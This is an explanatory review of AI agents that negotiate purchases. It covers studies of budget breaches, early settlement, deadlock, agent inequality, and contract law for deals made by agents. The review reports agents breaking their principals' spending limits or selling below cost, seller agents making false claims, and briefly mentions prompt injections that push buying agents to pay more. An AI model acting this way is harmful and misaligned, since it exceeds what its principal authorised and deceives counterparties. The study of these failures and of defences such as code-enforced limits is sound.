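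Anthropic's book exchange, Project Swap, gave a better comparison. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, and the model again mattered more than the instructions.

The negotiation competition run from MIT seems to point the other way. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) covers about 120,000 of its negotiations. The researchers invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so any lasting difference between agents had to come from their instructions. Participants could practise on sample cases and revise their instructions. In the final round, each agent faced every other across three cases: the sale of a chair, a lease between a landlord and a tenant, and a job offer.

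The differences between agents were consistent. The researchers calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent would typically be enough to pick out the same winner 95% of the time. The agent that scored best overall was instructed to plan before it spoke. It had to work out its own role and goals, rank the items at stake, set a walk-away price, guess the other side's priorities and compare several strategies, and keep these notes from its opponent. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed for itself. The rankings do not show how many dollars separated a good set of instructions from an average one.

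Differences in what the experiments varied explain much of the disagreement. In each, the factor that varied most made the most difference. The MIT competition gave everyone the same model and invited people to compete on instructions, with prizes for the best. Project Deal gave people very different models and took their instructions from a short interview.

The kind of instruction also matters. The Project Deal result concerns aggression, which had mixed effects in the competition too. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made, but they created less value with the other side and were no more likely to reach a deal. Warm agents got less from each deal but made more of them. An average over all negotiations could easily hide opposing effects like these.

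The competition's winning instructions were about preparation, which may help a small model from 2024 more than a recent one because many newer models plan before answering without being told to. The competition's successful prompt injection was against GPT-4o-mini and would probably work less often against a recent model. If so, clever instructions give less of an advantage with better models, and the MIT results overstate what a user could gain today.

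There is one instruction that moved prices a great deal in a 2026 test with recent models, and it concerns patience. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 why patience should matter. Suppose the buyer and seller take turns making offers over the $30 surplus from the desk chair, and each round of delay shrinks the value of the deal to them. Let *b* be the fraction of the value that the buyer keeps after each round and *s* the fraction that the seller keeps. If the buyer makes the first offer and both reason perfectly, she gets this share of the surplus:

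buyer's share = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *b* × *s*)

If the buyer loses 5% per round and the seller 10%, the buyer's share is 0.10 / 0.145, or 69%, and she pays about $49 for the chair. If the rates are swapped, her share falls to 34% and she pays about $60. The agent that loses less by waiting can refuse a poor offer, so it gets the larger share without having to lie or use a clever argument.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports an experiment in which agents were told how much each side would lose from delay. This setting explained 90% of the variation in how they divided the surplus. Model strength, the buyer's type and who proposed first together explained the other 10%. The setting doesn't have to match the user's real situation. A buyer who needs a chair this week can tell her agent to bargain as if she could wait for months, which the researchers call strategic patience. The best setting depended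 on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a user would have to test different settings to find it.

The 90% figure calls for caution, for the same reason as the comparison between Project Deal and the MIT competition. It is a share of the variation in this experiment, and the researchers varied patience on purpose. Each agent also knew how patient the other was supposed to be. In a real deal, the seller's agent would hear only a claim that the buyer was in no hurry, and could ignore it.

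Instructions can narrow the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one, especially if they set numbers, such as an opening price, a walk-away price and a number of rounds to wait. They are unlikely to close it, because the other side can write instructions too, and a stronger model will usually apply the same advice better.

### What might protect people with weaker agents

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) names this problem and defines it more broadly, to include differences in access to agents, in their quality, and in how many each party can run. A firm that can run a thousand agents, for example, has an advantage over a person with one. The paper argues that these differences could become a new social divide, though agents might also reduce some of the old ones.

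For someone with a weak agent, the fair comparison is often with having no agent. In *E-Commerce Bench*, even the worst of the 18 models kept ten percentage points more of the bargaining range than it would have by accepting opening quotes. A person who always pays the asking price could therefore gain from a mediocre agent, even if a richer neighbour's agent gains more. Project Deal had no market in which the employees bargained for themselves, so we can't tell whether the Haiku users were worse off than they would have been without agents.

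Sellers could set higher opening prices because they expect every buyer's agent to haggle. People with the weakest agents, and those with none, would then pay more than they did under posted prices.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two remedies that supporters of agent markets have proposed: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It expresses doubt that a solution will come easily, and both proposals have clear weaknesses.

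A basic service would give everyone a competent model, much as some countries provide a public lawyer. It would most help people whose agents are so weak that they accept deals that lose money. But a seller could still buy a better model or train its own to bargain, and such training moved prices a lot in the grocery experiment. Giving both sides the same model would not produce an even split either. The buyer got 40% on average when both sides used the same OpenAI model, and 70% when both used the same Qwen model. A public body that picked the standard model would be choosing, perhaps without knowing it, whether buyers or sellers did better.

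Matching agents by ability would stop the strongest from exploiting the weakest, but it requires a reliable measure of ability. A single score is a poor measure when rankings shift by thirteen places depending on the opponent. Matching would also shrink the market for people with weak agents, who could miss the lowest price if the shop offering it ran a strong agent. Rich people's agents would trade mostly with one another, which is close to the inequality that matching is meant to prevent.

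A marketplace could instead require every agent to disclose which model it runs on. Project Deal kept the model assignments secret, so it offers no evidence on whether people would choose differently if they knew. Disclosure would help a business that tests models before buying, but it would tell an ordinary shopper little unless she knew how well each model negotiates as a buyer and as a seller. It might also raise her price, because a selling agent that learned it was facing a small model could hold out longer or try tricks that work only on small models. The marketplace would have to verify each disclosure, because a weak agent would gain by posing as a strong one.

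Showing people what similar items sold for might do more good. A list of recent prices would have shown the owner of the folding bike that $38 was low, whichever model her agent used, and she could have set a higher minimum next time. Such a list works poorly for unusual goods, and it also shows other sellers the going rate, which can make silent price-fixing easier.

Auctions remove the haggling. When the winning seller receives the second-lowest asking price, a seller's agent only needs to state its true minimum, which a weak model can do as well as a strong one. A stronger model therefore has little advantage, at least once each agent knows its principal's limit.

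This works when several sellers offer the same thing, but the desk chair has one seller and one buyer. A marketplace could have both agents submit a price in secret and, if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, let them trade halfway between. If the agents honestly reported their limits of $70 and $40, the price would be $55. But each side gains by shading its report, the buyer downward and the seller upward. Suppose each limit could lie anywhere from $0 to $100 and both agents know this. In the standard solution, the buyer should bid about $55 and the seller should ask about $52, so they trade. But a buyer whose limit was $60 should bid about $48, and there would be no deal even though the chair is worth $20 more to her than to the seller. Choosing how much to shade takes skill, because shading too much loses deals and shading too little gets a worse price, so the better model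 keeps an advantage.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when two people each privately know their own limit, and either may value the item more, no voluntary trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys trading rules from traditional auctions to agent markets and concludes that such impossibility results persist, and that new technology changes only what they cost.

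Aldridge also thinks market design is increasingly limited by how much detail participants can report. An auction on price alone ignores other things a customer cares about in a kitchen repair, such as the start date, the materials and the guarantee. She could set those terms before asking for bids, but her agent would have to know what she wanted. Leaving them open would let bidders compete on them, but it would also bring back the negotiation in which the stronger model does better.

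## Do agents keep to the budgets they are given?

Even a poor negotiator can protect its user from the worst deals by refusing any price beyond the user's limit. The user can put that limit in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, or have software block any purchase above it. Zhu and colleagues tested instructions alone in their 2025 experiment with nine models, so no software stopped a buying agent from overspending or a selling agent from selling at a loss.

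### How often the agents broke their limits

The buyer's instructions set a budget that the agent was not to exceed under any circumstances, and the seller's instructions forbade it to sell below cost. For a laptop that retails at $1,000 and costs the shop $800, the buyer's five budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $900, $800 and $640.

The *out-of-budget rate* is the share of all negotiations that end in a deal above the buyer's budget. The *out-of-wholesale rate* is the share that end in a deal below the seller's cost.

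| Model | Out-of-budget rate as buyer | Out-of-wholesale rate as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The paper reports a rate above 10% for GPT-3.5 as a buyer in its text, but 6.25% in its table. The higher figure may apply to only some of the budgets.

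Buyers broke their budgets only when those budgets were below the retail price, as three of the five were. Each product went through the negotiation once per budget, so the breach rates at those three were on average five-thirds of the rates in the table, or nearly one negotiation in five for Qwen2.5-7B. People with the least to spend are therefore the most exposed to this failure.

Sellers sold below cost most often at the $640 budget, where the right result was no deal. Qwen2.5-7B did so almost 18.5% of the time, and even o4-mini, which never sold below cost at the other four budgets, sometimes did.

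Agents can exceed their budgets by a large amount. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article about the experiment from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000. The agent agreed to pay $900. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, advised people to use such agents only to search for information for now.

Across six of the models, better negotiators tended to have fewer failures of all kinds, but o3, the best negotiator overall, broke its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's low rate may partly reflect reluctance to buy at all, which would give it fewer chances to overspend. The rates are also subject to some measurement error because GPT-4o read the messages to decide whether the buyer had accepted and at what price. A few misreadings could matter for rates below 1%.

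### Do newer models keep to their limits?

The strongest models of 2026 almost never break a plain price limit. *TERMS-Bench*, published in May, tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each against a simulated counterparty. It measured the share of negotiations with a serious violation, such as a price beyond the agent's limit or an action the rules did not allow. Seven models had none, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The highest rates were 1.33% for GLM-5.1, 1.50% for Grok 4.20 and 2.06% (37 negotiations) for Qwen3.6-Plus. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. Only Qwen3.6-Plus closed a deal in any of these, once in 600 attempts.

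Small models still have trouble keeping to their budgets. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) measured how often agents in 111 buying and selling tasks proposed prices outside the acceptable range. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never did, Gemini 3 Flash did 2.7% of the time, and the small Llama-3.1-8B did 10.8% of the time.

Neither test repeats the 2025 experiment, so their results do not directly measure progress. *TERMS-Bench* also ran its models at their highest reasoning setting where they had one. It may have been an easier test of obedience, since GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, had no violations either.

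GPT-4o-mini did poorly when it had to work out for itself whether a deal was acceptable. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents were instructed to reject any contract that would lose them money, but 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in a loss-making contract. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third of the basic models, which unlike the other two can reason at length before it answers.

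The difficulty of the buyer's calculation explains much of this. A buyer in that study resells goods at $60 each without knowing exactly how many customers will come. Suppose it expects about 40 customers, give or take ten, and the seller offers 60 units for $2,600, or about $43 each. The buyer can expect to sell only about 40 of them for roughly $2,400, so it would lose about $200. The seller's calculation is easier because it only has to compare the payment with the cost of production. In 79% of the loss-making contracts, the buyer had paid more than it could expect to earn, and in the rest the seller had accepted less than its costs.

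The strongest models' clean record in that study comes from 720 negotiations against copies of themselves, and the researchers conclude that instructions are enough for models at that level. Their other results weaken this conclusion a little. When the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other, three contracts lost money for one side. Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three, a failure rate of about 0.6% across its 480 negotiations as a seller. A firm signing thousands of contracts would notice that rate.

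*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent set-ups on filling a shopping basket within a budget while using coupons, with no agent on the selling side. The results met the customer's budget 85% of the time when it was a spending cap and 87% of the time when it was a range. When the customer asked to spend "around" some amount, only 49% came close enough, mostly because agents treated the figure as a maximum and spent too little.

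### Paying more than the listed price

An agent can keep to its budget and still pay more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues call the share of completed deals in which this happens the *overpayment rate*. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes overpaid, mostly when their budget was 20% above retail. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay.

The researchers read a sample of the negotiations to see how this happened. An exchange of the kind they describe might go as follows, with invented figures. A buyer's agent has a budget of $1,200 for a laptop listed at $1,000. It asks whether the price is negotiable, and the seller's agent asks how much the buyer hopes to spend. The buyer's agent says it can go up to $1,200. The seller's agent then stops mentioning the list price and offers the laptop for $1,150, which it describes as well within budget. The buyer's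 agent accepts because $1,150 is less than $1,200.

The buyer has paid $150 more than she would have by buying directly from the listing, and the shop's profit has risen from $200 to $350. The deal still counts as a success under the out-of-budget rate. A software spending cap would also allow it, because the price is below the cap. A separate rule against paying more than the listed price would catch it, and software can apply that rule wherever there is a listed price.

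Zhu and colleagues write that they told buying agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. Their outline of the buyer's instructions includes this, but the full version in their appendix only tells the agent to keep its thoughts and strategy to itself. If the agents worked from the full version, those that revealed their budgets showed poor judgement more than disobedience.

An explicit instruction to protect private information might not have helped much. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested how much private information agents leaked in negotiations among several agents, with and without such an instruction. The instruction lowered the share that leaked by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. The test covered many kinds of private information, so it does not give a rate for leaked budgets.

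### Larger budgets and weaker bargaining

Buying agents also bargained less when they had more to spend, which Zhu and colleagues call *early settlement*. With a budget at or above the retail price, the agents tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, although they were told to get the lowest price possible. The average discount varied by almost nine percentage points across budget levels.

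That gap probably overstates the change in effort, because a tight budget forces a large discount on any deal that respects it. To buy the $1,000 laptop within budget, an agent with $900 has to get 10% off, and one with $800 has to get 20% off. If agents that could not get such a price made no deal, the average would leave out their failures. A fairer test would compare the $1,000 and $1,200 budgets, since neither forces a discount.

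Disclosing a budget can also help the buyer when the budget is low. An agent that truthfully tells the shop it has only $900 gives the seller a reason to lower its price, whereas an agent that mentions a budget of $1,200 gives the seller a reason to raise it.

Newer models still settle early. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers against a seller running on Gemini 3 Flash. The seller always opened above the most the buyer would pay, so the buying agent had to bring the price down to make a deal. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, but on average the buyers kept almost none of the surplus. In the chair example, this would be a seller opening at $85 and an agent settling at $69 or $70.

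The three newer models gathered information and made counteroffers in about 90% of their negotiations, much as a competent buyer would, but still ended with a poor price. GPT-4.1 mostly did neither. When the agents were told to push for the best possible outcome, GPT-5.4 improved the most, gaining an additional 12% of the available surplus, which would be $3.60 on the chair.

In *TERMS-Bench*, though, GPT-5.4 kept 53% of the surplus. The opponent probably explains most of the difference, because the simulated counterparties in *TERMS-Bench* conceded according to fixed rules, while Microsoft's seller was a language model that opened with an extreme price. A buyer whose agent faces a seller like Microsoft's could lose far more from weak bargaining than from the agent exceeding its budget.

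### Haggling after the final refusal

The last failure that Zhu and colleagues measured, *deadlock*, wastes time more than money. A negotiation deadlocks when it reaches the study's limit of 30 rounds with neither an agreement nor a clear rejection, and the *deadlock rate* is the share of negotiations that end this way. Most deadlocks came from buying agents that kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. Weaker models with low budgets did this most, especially Qwen2.5-7B.

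A buying agent can reasonably doubt a seller's "final" price, since selling agents often misstate their minimum. But if the buyer's budget is $640 and the laptop costs the shop $800, persistence won't help, and a buying agent that has received the same refusal ten times should end the negotiation.

Strong models now rarely deadlock. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 never ran out of time, while Qwen3-14B did in 20.7% of tasks and Llama-3.1-8B in 48.6%. Those timeouts also cost money, because deals were possible in the same tasks and the stronger models closed all of them.

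A few lines of code can stop a conversation that loops or stalls, whatever the model. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) added detectors that did this at the fourth turn in one scenario and the third message in another. A recovery step then sent a prepared message, and all five stalled conversations reached the agent's goal of a meeting, though five is a very small sample.

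### Telling an agent its limit and enforcing it

In the 2025 experiment, the principal told the agent its limit, but nothing enforced it. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested telling and enforcing separately, using agents that write code and have a budget of *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model processes. Software cut the agent off at its budget in some runs but not in others. The researchers separately varied whether the instructions mentioned the budget, and in some runs they replaced the mention with a sentence that had no useful content.

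Enforcing the budget cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but the share of tasks solved also fell by 20 percentage points. When the budget was enforced, telling the agent about it had no more effect than adding an empty sentence that didn't mention it. The empty sentence raised the share of tasks solved by 7.2 percentage points compared with no sentence, so without this control, that gain would have seemed to come from the budget notice.

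The comparison with bargaining is loose because a coding agent stops when it reaches its token budget, whereas a buying agent uses its limit to decide what to offer and when to leave. A buying agent that did not know its limit could negotiate for twenty rounds and agree on $75 for the chair, only for the software to block the purchase.

It is still worth enforcing a price limit in code when a model obeys instructions nearly all the time. Zero violations in 1,800 negotiations is consistent with a true violation rate of one in 600. More importantly, the counterparty can influence the model through its messages but has no way to change the code. If a prompt injection persuades a buying agent that its budget has doubled, the agent will try to pay more, but the code will still reject any amount over the original limit.

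A second language model is a poor substitute for that comparison. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, the agent's messages met the requirements in its instructions but failed at least one requirement that the instructions left out. A judge built from the same model approved four of the five messages, but a simple text-matching rule would have caught the failure. Code is especially well suited to checking price limits because they are numbers. For the resale contract, someone would also have to write the formula for expected profit into the code.

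Software can also take over pricing. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a broker that negotiates with trucking companies. A program sets every price, and a language model only puts its decisions into messages. Overall, this did about as well as a 20-billion-parameter model bargaining freely, although the free model did better against carriers that opened with extreme prices. The free model also took back an earlier offer 2.64 times per negotiation on average, partly because the researchers had deliberately not told it to avoid this. The program never took back an offer, and it is protected from prompt injection because it never reads the carriers' messages.

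### Should the agent know the limit?

An agent cannot reveal a limit it does not know. A buyer could tell her agent that a chair is worth $55 to her and keep her real limit of $70 in software the agent can't read. If the seller asked about her budget, the agent could reveal only the $55 figure. But if sellers' minimums were equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $70, an agent that refused to go above $55 would miss half of the sellers she could have bought from. So the agent needs some way to ask for more money when talks stall.

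An agent's offers can also reveal a limit it never states. Suppose an agent that knows the $70 limit offers $42, then $56, then $63. Each increase is half the one before, so the remaining increases would add up to $7, and a selling agent can work out the limit from three offers. The hand-written bargaining rules that *TERMS-Bench* uses for comparison leak limits in the same way, since they give up a fixed share of the remaining distance each time. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, reduced this leak by adding randomness to the offers. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this cut an opponent's accuracy in guessing private limits by 43% to 50%, while the rate of successful deals stayed above 90%.

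The software that enforces the budget can also reveal the limit. If it refuses any price above $70 and the agent tells the seller about each refusal, the seller could start at $90 and come down a dollar at a time until a purchase went through at the full $70. The software should allow only a few refused attempts with any one seller, and the agent should not explain why it is turning a price down.

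The software also has to check the price before the agent commits to it. If it compares the price with the limit only at payment, it blocks the charge to the iPhone buyer's card, but her agent has already told the seller that it accepts $900. A safer design checks each acceptance before it is sent and blocks any above the limit, so the seller never receives a promise the buyer did not authorise.

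## Who is bound when two agents agree, and what do the agents owe each side?

An agent's acceptance can create a contract that a court will enforce. In nearly all of the United States, two agents can bind their principals to a deal that no person has read.

### The American statute

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is a model statute that each state can pass as its own law. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article from the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. New Yorkers can rely on the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which has a similar rule.

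Section 14 covers "electronic agents", programs that start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. Two of them can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the version in force in that state, has the same wording.

The act's official comments reject the defence that a principal never intended to make a particular deal, on the ground that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. When the woman buying the desk chair gives her agent a $70 limit and sends it to negotiate, she supplies all the intention the law requires. Under section 9, her agent's acts count as hers, just as a purchase order counts as hers if an employee types her name on it with her permission.

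The drafters had simpler programs in mind. In their example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when stock runs low, and a supplier's computer accepts because the order falls within preset limits. The comments describe such a program as a tool with no will of its own, whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also acknowledge that AI might one day produce agents able to act autonomously, and leave courts free to read the definition accordingly. A language model that negotiates fits the definition easily, but its user has much less idea of what it will do, because it can agree to any term that two models can put into words, not just the kinds of orders its user has described.

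Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Ordinary contract law decides what its terms are and whether a party can escape it.

### A rule on errors that covers people but not their agents

Section 10 lets a person cancel some mistaken orders. Suppose she deals directly with a shop's agent and types 10 chairs when she means one. If the shop's agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel, as long as she tells the shop promptly, returns the chairs and has not benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms of sale.

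She loses this right once she uses her own agent. If she types a limit of $700 instead of $70, she made the error while dealing with her own agent, and the rule covers only errors made while dealing with someone else's. If she types $70 and her agent misreads it as $700, the agent made the error, and the comments limit the rule to human errors. In both cases she must rely on the general law of mistake, which is harder to use.

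Under another part of section 10, if the two sides have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that side can cancel a deal containing an error the procedure would have exposed. This applies to machine errors as well as human ones. A marketplace could therefore require both agents to repeat the item, quantity and price before closing, and a seller whose agent skipped the check would risk losing the sale. The check would catch a wrong figure in a message, but not a bad price that an agent had reasoned its way into accepting, because the agent would repeat that price correctly.

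### The United Nations template

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts commercial laws for states to copy, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide.

The basic rules of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting resemble the American ones. Under article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A party cannot disown an action solely because its outcome was unexpected. The guide to the Model Law explains that earlier texts assumed businesses ran their own systems, while the Model Law also covers people who use a system that another company built and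 operates.

Article 8 goes further than the American act, because it works when both sides use agents. One side cannot hold the other to an agent's action if two conditions are met:

- the agent's principal could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the side that wants to rely on it knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it.

If a software fault made the chair seller's agent offer the chair for $4, a buyer who had seen the $65 listing probably could not hold the seller to that price. The guide extends the article to interference by third parties, so the article might well cover prompt injection too. A seller who planted an instruction in his listing would find it hard to deny that he knew the buyer did not expect her agent to obey it.

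Article 8 is optional, however. Some drafters thought existing rules were enough and that a new one could interfere with them. Even in a state that enacts Article 8, the parties can agree not to apply it, so a marketplace could exclude it in its terms of use.

A model law has no force until a state enacts it, and this one is probably too new to have spread far. Its 1996 predecessor on electronic commerce took 28 years to reach more than 90 states, by 2024. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes an effort to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including this one. Some states already have its central rule because a 2005 UN convention recognises contracts between automated systems. That convention was in force in 18 states when UNCITRAL adopted the new law.

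### Europe, Britain and the recent cases

The European Union has no direct equivalent of section 14. Its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to allow contracts by electronic means, and national law settles most other questions. English judges have reached a similar position through cases, starting with a 1971 decision that a car park's ticket machine could make an offer for its owner. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in 2021 that existing law could handle contracts made by computer code. It was less confident about autonomous systems in its 2025 discussion paper on AI, which raised the possibility of giving some of them legal personality so that a person could sue the AI itself.

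European and British consumers, unlike most Americans, can also usually cancel a purchase made at a distance from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. This right does not seem to depend on the buyer having placed the order herself. It does not cover purchases from private sellers, such as the desk chair, or purchases made by businesses.

Recent law on AI agents has mostly dealt with questions other than who is bound when two agents agree. Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity was about whether Perplexity's shopping agent could enter customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself. A California statute in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not determine when a deal between agents is valid.

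### A laptop at twice the list price

Suppose a woman's laptop breaks just before she starts a job, and she tells her agent to replace it for no more than $2,200. A shop lists the model she wants at $1,000. The shop's agent falsely claims that the manufacturer has stopped making the model, that the listing is out of date and that other shops charge $2,400. Her agent agrees to pay $2,000, and neither she nor the shopkeeper reads the messages until the laptop has arrived.

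Her agent's acceptance counts as hers, so she has lost $1,000 unless she can undo the deal. Her best argument is misrepresentation. In American law, a buyer can generally cancel a contract if the other side made a false statement of fact that was important to her decision and she was justified in relying on it. She does not have to prove that the shopkeeper knew it was false. The shopkeeper might reply that her agent could have checked other shops in seconds. Courts do not usually excuse a false statement just because the buyer was careless, but there is little guidance on how careful a program that can check fifty shops ought to be. She has better evidence than most buyers because the agents' messages are in writing.

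The wording of the claim matters a great deal:

| The shop's agent writes | Could she probably cancel? |
|---|---|
| "The manufacturer has stopped making this model." | Yes, because it is a false statement of fact about the product |
| "Another buyer has offered $1,950." | Probably, if no such buyer exists |
| "The owner won't take less than $1,900." | Probably not, because courts tend to treat such claims as ordinary bargaining |
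| "This is a great price for a great machine." | No, because it is sales talk |

Under these rules, the commonest kind of dishonesty in the experiments, misleading claims about reservation prices, would seldom undo a deal.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided a simpler case, in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. He had used the chatbot himself, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a buyer's agent can reasonably rely on what a seller's agent tells it.

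Her second argument is *mistake*. When only one side is mistaken, American law generally lets that side cancel if it did not bear the risk of the mistake and the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The shop had reason to know because of its own listing. But the shop could argue that she accepted the risk of a high price by allowing her agent to spend $2,200. Without the false claim she would have very little chance, since a bad bargain is not in itself a mistake.

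The nearest precedent, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), shows how hard this argument can be. After a technical failure, programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court held that the trades were valid contracts. To decide whether the winning side knew of the mistake, it looked at what the person who programmed that side's software knew. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody at the laptop shop wrote the sentence about the manufacturer, so a court could learn almost nothing from the programmer's state of mind. UNCITRAL considered giving judges guidance on what a party "knows" when a system acts for it, but left the matter to them.

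Her third argument, lack of *authority*, would matter if she had set a limit of $1,100 and her agent had ignored it. A human employee who exceeds his instructions may fail to bind his employer, unless the employer gave the other side reason to think he had permission. American agency law has traditionally treated a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent. On that view, she would be responsible for the program's malfunction, and her private limit would not release her. A court that treated the AI like an employee might release her, but the shop would then bear a loss that it could not have foreseen and could not recover from the AI, which owns nothing.

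A limit that the shop knew about would help the buyer in court, under article 8 or the employee rule, but disclosing it would weaken her in the negotiation. She could instead have her agent announce a rule that reveals no private figure, such as "I have no authority to pay more than the listed price." A shop that then accepted $2,000 for a $1,000 laptop could hardly claim that it had relied on the agent's authority.

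She might also blame the company that supplied her agent, but the UN text leaves such claims to other law, and the company's terms of service will often limit them. Hiring a lawyer over a $1,000 loss could cost more than she would recover, so a refund from the shop or a marketplace's dispute process would probably help her more than any of these doctrines. If she lived in France, she could return the laptop within 14 days.

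### What "don't exist yet" gets right

American states adopted rules on contracts between electronic agents long before language models could bargain. Anthropic therefore overstated the gap in contract law when it wrote, in its account of Project Deal, that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". A person who received the wrong goods in a trade like Project Deal's could rely on ordinary contract law.

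The law is much less clear about what happens when an agent performs badly. No settled rule determines whose knowledge counts when a model writes a falsehood, whether a private spending limit affects the other side, or how the user and the supplier of an agent should share a loss. These contract statutes also don't require an agent to look for a good price. A buying agent that paid the first of three sellers without reading the other offers would bind its principal as firmly as one that compared all three.

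Human intermediaries often have duties to their clients. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that Anthropic's researchers compared their book-trading agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. The book-trading agents might well have failed that test, since they often misjudged what their principals liked.

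A broker who cheats a client can lose his licence and pay damages, but a program can do neither, so any duty an AI agent owes its user would have to fall on the company that supplies it. If that company also runs the marketplace and sells prominent placement, a duty to seek the best price would conflict with its advertising income, and the rule would have to specify which comes first.

### How hard should an agent press?

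An agent's duty to its own principal does not settle how it should treat the other side. In October 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this. According to Colliander's summary, the company wanted to know how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome, in everything from haggling over goods to negotiating a salary. It had explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It was also weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". A second summary, in 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), describes this as work on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Anthropic declined to comment.

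The rules for lawyers partly answer what an agent owes each side. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, forbid a lawyer to lie to the other side about a material fact. The official comments say that statements about the price a client would accept ordinarily do not count as material facts, and that a lawyer need not press for every advantage a client might gain. These rules restrict a lawyer's methods but do not determine how the two sides divide the money.

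The first argument for loyalty is that a principal cannot watch her agent's negotiations, so she must trust it not to give away part of her surplus without her consent. In the chair deal, a selling agent that knew the buyer's limit but insisted on an even split would get $55 instead of $69, costing its principal $14. Such an agent would also be easy to cheat, because a strong agent could pose as a weak one to win concessions.

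A company that supplies the agents on both sides of many deals has reason for caution, because its idea of a fair split would decide how the gains are divided, without either principal having a say. Lawyers avoid this problem because they generally may not represent both sides of a negotiation.

The case for restraint is that the lawyers' model depends on two capable opponents, whereas one agent can be much more capable than the other, and the losing principal may never notice the difference. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT negotiation study, told the Financial Times that strong models could give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative, but that inequality would grow if the best agents went mainly to those with the most resources. Restraint is also in most users' interest if they are sometimes on the weaker side, though someone who always has the strongest agent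 doesn't have this reason to support it.

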